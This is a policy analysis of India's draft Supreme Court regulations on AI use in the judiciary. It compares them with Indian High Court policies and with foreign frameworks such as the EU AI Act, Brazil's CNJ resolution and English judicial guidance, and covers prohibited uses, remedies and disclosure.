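National Law University, Jodhpur proposes giving every High Court at most 24 months from the Supreme Court's notification to bring in the rules. It is concerned that litigants in one state could have AI translation while those in another still depend on manual procedures. A deadline would keep such differences from becoming permanent, but the draft does not identify the legal authority for imposing one on the High Courts.

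The Supreme Court could also give directions in a judgment, which would bind the other courts. It could do so in its pending case about the invented citations in Vijayawada. Such directions would suit a short duty, such as opening every cited authority, much better than a scheme of committees, registers and audits.

### The High Court policies already in force

Several High Courts have already made their own rules, some of them much stricter than the draft. Kerala's High Court issued the first policy on 19 July 2025, for the trial courts it supervises. Judges there may use only approved tools, and may not use AI to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. India TV's *Kerala High Court bans AI use in judicial decisions* (2025) reported that the policy covers AI-powered legal research databases as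 well as chatbots. Unlike the draft, the policy requires courts to record which tools they use and how the output was checked. A breach can lead to disciplinary action, according to NDTV.

Gujarat's High Court released an AI policy three months before Mishra and colleagues' submission was due, although they call Kerala's policy the only Indian precedent. Prasad (2026) reports in *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* that Justice Vikram Nath of the Supreme Court unveiled the Gujarat policy on 4 April 2026. According to the text reposted by TaxGuru, the High Court issued it under Articles 225 and 227. It covers trial judges, court staff and the High Court's registry.

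Gujarat's policy bans AI for judicial reasoning, bail, sentencing, drafting orders, and sorting or summarising evidence. AI may not write a judgment "even if subsequently reviewed by a judge". A Gujarat judge who asked AI for a draft order, a proposed sentence or a summary of testimony would commit misconduct. The Supreme Court's draft might allow the first two. Where Gujarat's policy allows a summary, the officer must read the original before acting on the summary.

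The Gujarat policy also contradicts itself. Its introduction limits AI to legal research and the distribution of work among judges, but a later clause allows translation, transcription and a structural outline for a judgment. An outline can easily influence the reasoning that the policy reserves for the judge. The High Court's Chief Justice Sunita Agarwal said in May that the aim was to preserve public trust and not to prohibit AI, according to LiveLaw's *Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making 'Risky'* (2026).

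The Punjab and Haryana High Court went further on research. In a letter on 6 April, it told trial judges not to use AI tools for writing judgments or for legal research, and warned of unspecified action against anyone who did, as News Arena India's *Punjab and Haryana HC bars AI use in judgments* (2026) reported. The letter's list of tools was open-ended, so it could cover LegRAA, the research assistant that the Supreme Court is piloting. Anoop Chitkara, a judge of that High Court, sits on the committee whose draft would permit the use of AI for legal research.

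The High Court of Jammu & Kashmir and Ladakh took a milder approach in June. It cautioned trial judges against relying on unverified precedents and AI research, and held the judge who writes an order solely responsible for its accuracy (Verma, 2026, *HC cautions Judicial Officers against blind reliance on AI, unverified citations*).

If these High Courts adopted the draft, regulation 54 would govern conflicts with their existing policies. Under that regulation, other law on the subject prevails over the draft, and the draft prevails over administrative instructions only where it gives people more protection. A stricter policy would therefore probably survive, whether a court classed it as law or as an instruction. Gujarat's policy might not, because its last clause makes it subject to directions from the Supreme Court. Regulation 16(2) would also require Punjab and Haryana to justify in writing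 its ban on research.

National Law University, Jodhpur worries that "any other law" could include ministry circulars, which would let the government override the courts' rules. It wants the regulations to rank below the Constitution and statutes but above all executive instructions. That would be clearer than the current wording, which ranks the regulations above such instructions only when the regulations are more protective.

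### A forbidden question about bail

Suppose the regulations are in force and a trial judge asks an approved research chatbot how likely an accused man is to flee. It answers "80 per cent", and the judge refuses bail. This breaks the ban on risk scoring in regulation 20(1)(d).

Regulation 21 requires an immediate report to the AI Secretariat but, as Mishra and colleagues point out, does not specify who must make it. The judge may be the only person who knows what happened. If a report arrives, the AI Committee holds an enquiry and orders whatever remedial measures it considers appropriate, which may include suspending the tool. The regulation sets no deadline.

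National Law University, Jodhpur proposes suspending the tool automatically during the enquiry and withdrawing it if the committee confirms the breach. This makes sense for software designed to score people. In the bail example, though, the fault lies mainly with the judge's question, and suspending the chatbot would deprive every other judge who uses it of a legitimate research tool. The committee could instead have the supplier block such questions.

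Regulation 21 does not require anyone to tell the accused about the breach. If he learns of it, regulation 52 lets him apply "at the earliest opportunity" to the court that used the tool. He must show that the banned use harmed him, directly or indirectly, and extra time in jail should easily qualify. Only parties can apply, so a witness whom a chatbot had labelled a liar could not.

The application goes to the same court, so the judge who asked the forbidden question might have to rule on the complaint. National Law University, Jodhpur proposes sending these complaints to a higher court and adding a right of appeal, which regulation 52 lacks. Under its proposal, appeals from a district court's decision would go to the High Court's AI Committee. That is a poor choice because the committee may have approved the tool in question. An ordinary High Court bench would be more independent.

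The court may make "appropriate orders", which could include reconsidering bail. Its power would be much narrower after a conviction. India's criminal procedure statute, the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, 2023, generally stops a court from changing a judgment it has signed except to correct clerical errors, and under regulation 54 the statute prevails. The convicted person would have to appeal.

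The procedure also covers only the uses that regulation 20 prohibits. National Law University, Jodhpur notes that a party injured by a court's failure to check an AI translation of a judgment could not use it, and proposes extending it to a breach of any regulation. High Courts might be able to do this themselves, since regulation 52(2) lets them set procedures for grievances about the use of AI generally. Regulation 23 also lets the Apex Body hear such grievances, but the body can only recommend action.

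Regulation 53 preserves every other legal remedy. For the accused, an ordinary bail application to a higher court would probably be quicker, and he would not have to prove that the judge had used AI. He could also petition the High Court or the Supreme Court under the Constitution, a right that no regulation can remove. A claim for damages against the judge would almost certainly fail, because the Judges (Protection) Act, 1985 shields judges from lawsuits over their judicial acts.

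### Consequences for the judge and the judgment

The draft sets no penalty for a judge who breaches the rules. Regulation 8(1) makes officers accountable for decisions they reach with AI, but attaches no consequence. Mishra and colleagues object that regulation 21 provides for suspending the AI system but not for acting against the person who misused it. The committee's power to order "remedial measures" might cover sending a judge for training, but punishment would need a clearer basis. By contrast, a lawyer who files false AI-generated material faces whatever orders the court thinks fit, and a supplier can lose its contract.

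Discipline would have to come from outside the draft. A High Court can discipline a trial judge under Article 235 and the service rules, and Gujarat's policy treats every breach as misconduct. Judges of the High Courts and the Supreme Court are much better protected, since removing one requires a vote in both houses of Parliament. Asking an AI system a forbidden question about bail could therefore damage a trial judge's career but would carry very little risk for a senior judge.

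National Law University, Jodhpur wants disciplinary, contractual or legal consequences for anyone responsible for a breach. Such consequences are reasonable for a judge who hides or repeats a breach. But automatic discipline for a first mistake could discourage judges from reporting their own breaches, and regulation 21 depends on reports that often only the judge can make. The committee could require the person who used the tool to report a breach, with leniency for prompt reports and a separate offence for concealment.

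The draft also does not specify whether a judgment would survive a breach. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the Supreme Court set aside an order because invented authorities had entered the decision, and similar reasoning would probably undo a bail refusal that relied on a banned risk score. The comparison is not exact, because a risk score, unlike an invented authority, may be accurate. If a breach did not affect the reasoning, the judgment should stand. For example, if a court's supplier trained a model on a case file without approval, the party who won that case should not have to fight it again.

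### How absolute the prohibitions are

Regulation 20 describes its nine prohibitions as "absolute and non-derogable". Four of them contain exceptions.

| Prohibited use | Exception | Who can satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Training, testing or refining AI with personal data | Prior approval, and compliance with data protection law | The Apex Body or an AI Committee |
| (c) Adjudication or sentencing by AI | A human in the loop, who treats the output as advice | The judge |
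| (g) Surveillance or continuous monitoring | Specific authorisation by law | Whoever makes that law |
| (h) AI output as independent evidence | Full disclosure that AI generated it | The person submitting it |

For these four, "absolute" can only mean that nobody may waive the condition. That gives real protection under clause (h) but very little under clause (a), where a committee can grant approval. The bans on risk scoring and on predicting a person's conduct have no such exceptions and come closest to being absolute.

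Mishra and colleagues would delete the exception for surveillance because it threatens privacy, confidential communications with lawyers and the independence of trial judges. National Law University, Jodhpur, objects that the exception has no test of necessity or proportionality, although the Supreme Court required both in its 2017 privacy ruling, *Puttaswamy*. Deleting the exception would change little where Parliament had authorised the monitoring, because regulation 54 already lets a statute override the regulations. The greater risk is that a High Court's own rules might count as "applicable law", which would let the court authorise continuous monitoring of the trial judges it supervises. Limiting the exception to Acts of Parliament and state legislatures would prevent that.

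A similar problem arises with regulation 19(1)(j), which permits AI for "court performance assessment". Mishra and colleagues fear that courts could use this permission to profile individual judges, and would limit it to institution-level figures, such as the number of pending cases. A dashboard that updated each judge's output daily would arguably be continuous monitoring, in which case the ban in regulation 20 would override the permission.

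Outside regulation 20, a Chief Justice could relax or modify any rule for a particular court, tool or situation, as long as the change did not violate the general principles in Chapter II. National Law University, Jodhpur warns that this could weaken audits, impact assessments and human-in-the-loop requirements across a whole state. A Chief Justice could indeed lengthen the interval between audits, and probably waive an assessment. But regulation 12, one of the general principles, requires a human in the loop for high-risk uses, so this protection is safer than the university suggests.

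The remedies are less protected than the prohibition because regulations 21 and 52 are outside Chapter II. A Chief Justice could try to relax the duty to report a breach or the injured party's right to apply, while leaving the prohibition in place. The injured party could object that this denied access to justice, which regulation 5 protects.

Regulation 56 would require the Chief Justice to record reasons for any relaxation, but not to publish them. It requires notice to the Apex Body within two weeks of a "modification", so a Chief Justice could argue that a relaxation needs no notice. National Law University, Jodhpur wants the Chief Justice to consult the Apex Body beforehand where liberty, fundamental rights or high-risk tools are involved. It also wants courts to publish the administrative directions that regulation 55 allows. If courts published relaxations as well, lawyers could challenge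 one before it affected many cases.

The prohibitions could also change through amendment. Regulation 57 requires the Supreme Court AI Committee to review the regulations periodically. It does not set an interval, or specify who may amend the regulations or whether a High Court that had adopted the old text would have to accept the new one. National Law University, Jodhpur proposes that the committee publish its review for comment before finalising it.

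Under regulation 1(2), the Chief Justice of a High Court might be able to avoid regulation 20 without relaxing or amending it, by leaving it out of the notification that brings the other provisions into force. The committee could prevent this by requiring that any notification permitting courts to use AI bring the prohibitions and remedies into force on the same day.

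## How other countries limit AI in judging

The Supreme Court of India's draft is more detailed than most foreign rules on AI in courts, but some of those rules have a firmer legal basis. The European Union's AI Act is legislation, and Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which supervises the country's courts, adopted binding rules in *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). China's Supreme People's Court set its policy in a December 2022 opinion on AI in the judicial field. Judges in England and Wales have the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) and, since 9 October 2026, the *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, advises all countries in its *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals*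 (2025).

| System | May AI draft a decision? | May it score a person? | Must the parties be told? | Is the rule binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India (draft) | Probably, with specific approval and independent evaluation by the judge | No | Yes, if the use may affect the proceedings | Not in force; legal authority unclear |
| European Union | Yes, under the rules for high-risk AI | Predicting crime from profiling alone is banned; other scores are generally high-risk | Yes, if a high-risk system helps decide about an individual | Yes, but most duties for courts start on 2 December 2027 |
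| Brazil | Yes, on the judge's instructions | Not to predict crime or to rate claims or testimony | Not in the decision itself, but the court must log the use | Yes, except on the Supreme Federal Court |
| China | Yes, as an aid to the judge | No specific ban | No duty in each case | Court policy, not legislation |
| England and Wales | No express ban, but AI may not displace the judge's reasoning | No specific ban, but AI may not determine the outcome | Not generally | Guidance and policy, not legislation |
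| UNESCO | Only as assistance | Not as the decisive factor | No enforceable duty | No |

### Where the rules get their force

Brazil's Constitution gives the National Council of Justice (CNJ) administrative control over every court except the Supreme Federal Court, so one resolution on AI could bind nearly all of them. The resolution came into force in mid-2025, 120 days after publication, and courts had a year from publication to make their existing tools comply. India has no equivalent body, so its draft would need a separate notification from each High Court's chief justice.

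Mishra and colleagues write that they know of no judicial AI framework as centralised as the Indian draft, but Brazil's comes close. Each Brazilian court first assesses the risk of its own tools, but a national committee can move a tool into a higher risk category, order an impact assessment and set the minimum frequency of audits. The committee includes representatives of the bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society, who may speak but not vote. India's Advocates-on-Record, who want more places on the country's governing bodies, could cite this as a modest precedent.

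The AI Act binds all EU member states, but its main duties for courts do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The Chinese opinion is neither a statute nor a judicial interpretation, the form in which the Supreme People's Court issues binding rules. Lower courts still have strong reasons to follow it, because the Supreme People's Court supervises their work. No replacement was known as of early December 2026. The English guidance sets no penalties, although a judge who relied on false AI output could face an appeal or a complaint.

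### Who decides before the draft is written

None of these legal systems lets AI make the judge's decision. They differ in how much of the preparation AI may do, and Brazil draws the most useful distinction. The annex to its resolution classifies writing supporting text for a judgment as low-risk if the judge gives the instructions, especially on the merits, and settles the final version. It classifies drawing conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts, and weighing evidence in a contested case, as high-risk.

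A Brazilian judge who has already decided a case may ask a commercial chatbot to draft the reasons, but not to say who should win, because Brazil's resolution bars private and external language models from high-risk work. A court could use its own system for that question, but only with continuous monitoring, regular audits and an impact assessment whose conclusions are public. The judge would remain fully responsible for the decision.

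India's draft does not distinguish between these two requests. Brazil's distinction would be worth copying, but it is hard to enforce because the compulsory log only has to record that the judge used AI, not what the judge had decided beforehand.

The EU's AI Act classes a tool as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. This would cover most software that drafts the reasoning in a judgment. The Act exempts tools that perform narrow procedural tasks, do preparatory work or improve work a person has already completed, provided they do not materially influence the decision or profile people. A program that corrects the grammar of a finished judgment should be exempt.

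The supplier's intended purpose also matters, because a company that sells a general chatbot may not have designed it for judges. If a court adopts the chatbot for legal analysis, it may have changed the chatbot's purpose and taken on the supplier's duties under the Act. Those duties include technical documentation, which the court would struggle to produce because it did not build the model. This could push European courts towards specialist legal products, whose suppliers would have to produce the documentation.

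China's opinion encourages courts to use AI to review evidence, find similar cases and help generate legal documents. But however far the technology develops, AI may not replace a judge, and its results may serve only as a reference. The Intermediate People's Court in Shenzhen introduced a system in 2024 that uses a language model at many stages of a case, from filing to drafting the judgment. The judge must revise and approve the draft, so the system is compatible with the opinion as long as that review is genuine.

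The English rules are more cautious about legal analysis. The position statement prohibits AI from deciding outcomes or replacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. AI might be allowed to write a draft to a judge's instructions, but probably not to suggest a criminal sentence before the judge had formed a view. India's draft rules would apparently allow such a suggestion as advice.

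The English guidance also contains a rule that the Indian committee could adopt: "Judges must always read the underlying documents." India's draft does not specify whether judges must read the case file. Under the English rule, a judge who took the facts of a 500-page case from a summary alone would clearly be in breach. The rule would also reduce the time that AI saves, since the judge would have to read the 500 pages as well as the summary.

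English policy on legal research may be changing. The guidance does not recommend AI for legal research, because chatbots are a poor way to find information that a judge cannot verify. However, Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases* reports that in June 2026 the government planned a trial of AI assistants for criminal cases in the Crown Court that would include legal research. The two positions are compatible if the assistants link to real judgments that the judge can open.

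UNESCO's guidelines rule out delegating judicial functions to AI and letting automated systems have a decisive influence, according to *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*, a summary by the law firm Marval. The limit on decisive influence may be stricter than India's ban on decisions based "solely" on AI-generated material, because a judge could consider several sources and still let the AI's recommendation decide the case.

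### A ban on scores or conditions for using them

Supreme Court Observer contrasts India's prohibitions with the EU's approach, which treats many judicial uses of AI as high-risk and imposes compliance duties on them. But the EU also bans one kind of risk score. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to criminal activity.

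A bail score based on a defendant's previous convictions and missed court dates might therefore be lawful in Europe. From December 2027, the supplier would have to manage the score's risks, check the training data for bias, document how the score works and state its accuracy. It would also have to design the score so that a person could understand its limits, override it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Before using the score, the court would have to assess its effect on fundamental rights and assign trained people to oversee it.

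India's draft bans the same score however accurate it is. The European approach can allow a tool that proves better than unaided judges, which is valuable if judges are jailing people unnecessarily. But it needs suppliers who test honestly and authorities who can check their claims. Many Indian courts lack staff with those skills, so a ban is easier to enforce. The draft also imposes duties similar to the EU's, including an impact assessment and regular audits, on the tools it permits.

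Brazil is closer to India on scoring people. Its resolution prohibits systems that evaluate people's traits or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending as part of the reasoning for a decision. It also prohibits ranking people by behaviour, social situation or personality to judge how plausible their claims or testimony are. Brazil goes further than India by banning emotion recognition from biometric patterns, and National Law University, Jodhpur wants the Indian committee to add the same ban.

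India's ban also covers more kinds of prediction. It would apply to a program that estimated whether a witness would attend a hearing, while Brazil's clause on prediction might not, because it concerns crime. Brazil also classes tools that detect patterns in past decisions as low-risk, provided that a human still evaluates the case and the tool makes no moral judgments about evidence or people. India would ban such a tool if it forecast who would win.

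In England and Wales, neither text specifically mentions risk scores. Probation officers there already use the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, a statistical reoffending score, in the assessments that inform their reports to sentencing judges. The score comes from a formula based mainly on age, sex and criminal record, which may not count as AI. An Indian court that calculated such a score with an algorithm would probably break the draft's ban.

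### What a litigant learns

Brazilian judges may choose whether to mention in a decision that generative AI helped write it. The court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. Courts must also tell the public in plain language about AI in the services they provide. A party may therefore know that the court has an AI drafting tool without knowing whether the judge used it in their case.

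The English guidance also does not generally require judges to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, but some do anyway. In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a tax tribunal judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed that he had used AI to summarise the documents, and wrote that he had checked the summaries and had not used AI for legal research. His statement was only a few paragraphs long, which suggests that disclosure need not burden judges heavily.

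Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a court that uses a high-risk system to help decide about an individual must tell that person it is doing so. The duty does not cover companies, so a business in an insolvency case would have no right to notice under it. Anyone the decision significantly affects may also ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

That explanation is easier to give than the full account of a tool's reasoning that India's draft requires. A judge can truthfully say that a tool found three precedents and that the judge rejected one, but possibly no one can explain how the language model chose those three. The European right is therefore easier for litigants to use, although it reveals less about whether the tool is reliable.

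### User control and the presumption in favour of AI

Another example is the non-binding 2018 ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, issued by a commission of the Council of Europe. The Council is a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members. The charter's fifth principle, "under user control", is that AI tools should leave their users informed and in control of their choices.

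Under this principle, judges must be able to review the data behind an AI result and must not be bound by the result. Litigants should be told of any AI processing of their case and should have the right to object and be heard directly by a court.

Mishra and colleagues contrast this principle with regulations 16 and 17 of the Indian draft, which create a presumption in favour of adopting AI responsibly. But the charter protects people who use a tool or are affected by it, while the presumption applies to institutions deciding whether to introduce one, so a High Court could introduce every useful tool it found and still let each judge ignore the output.

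The main conflict arises when a court makes a tool compulsory, as Kerala has done for recording testimony, or when a litigant does not want AI involved. Regulation 43 would entitle litigants to notice of some uses of AI but would not let them refuse. A general right of refusal could be costly if it forced courts to keep a stenographer for every hearing. A right to refuse AI advice on the merits, but not the software that prints a summons, would be more practical.

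Other countries also promote AI. Brazil's CNJ may reward courts that develop tools together. If a court provides no suitable AI system, its judges may subscribe to one themselves, but they must first complete training and must report their use to the court. The national committee may restrict a commercial chatbot if there is a breach of the conditions for its use or a "well-founded" fear of one. This rule is more cautious than India's presumption, but it also requires a reason for the restriction.

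On paper, China's opinion gives users strong control by letting them decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time, but practice may have differed. In July 2022, five months before the opinion, the *South China Morning Post* reported that judges had to consult an AI system on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. The opinion may have relaxed this practice, but it also supports software that warns when a judgment deviates from the usual pattern. A judge whose superiors see those warnings has a reason to follow the system even if no rule requires it. The override log that Reddy proposes for India could have the same effect.

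### Results so far

There is little evidence on whether any of these rules prevents bad decisions. The EU's high-risk duties have not started, and no figures from Brazil's compulsory logs had been found by early December 2026. Brazil had at least one case like the one in Vijayawada before it adopted the resolution. In November 2023, the news agency AFP reported that the CNJ was investigating a federal judge over a ruling written with ChatGPT that cited non-existent precedents. Comparing the number of such cases before and after the resolution would be a useful test, but only if courts checked for false citations equally carefully in both periods.

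The largest claims come from China. In the 2022 newspaper report, an official of the Supreme People's Court estimated that the country's "smart court" system had cut judges' workload by more than a third and, between 2019 and 2021, had saved citizens 1.7 billion working hours. These figures cover the whole digital court system, including online services, so they don't isolate AI's contribution. They also predate the opinion and do not measure whether judgments became more accurate.

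Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that AI-assisted legal tools increased case processing in Argentina by nearly 300 per cent. The figure appears to come from Prometea, a program used by the public prosecutor's office in Buenos Aires, where output reportedly rose from about 130 to 490 cases a month. If so, it is about prosecutors preparing legal opinions, and is weak evidence of what AI would do for judges.

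England's pilots covered summaries, transcripts, redaction, chronologies and document analysis. They also tested how much human checking AI output needs, according to Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. Published error rates from these pilots would help India decide how much checking to require, but neither the position statement nor the press coverage appears to include any. A review described by Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, found that the justice system measures AI's effect on efficiency but not whether it helps people with their legal problems.

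The use of AI in justice systems has also spread faster than rules for it. In a 2023 survey that UNESCO (2024) cites in its consultation draft, 44 per cent of people working in justice systems had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9 per cent said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. Several countries have adopted rules since the survey, so the gap may have narrowed.
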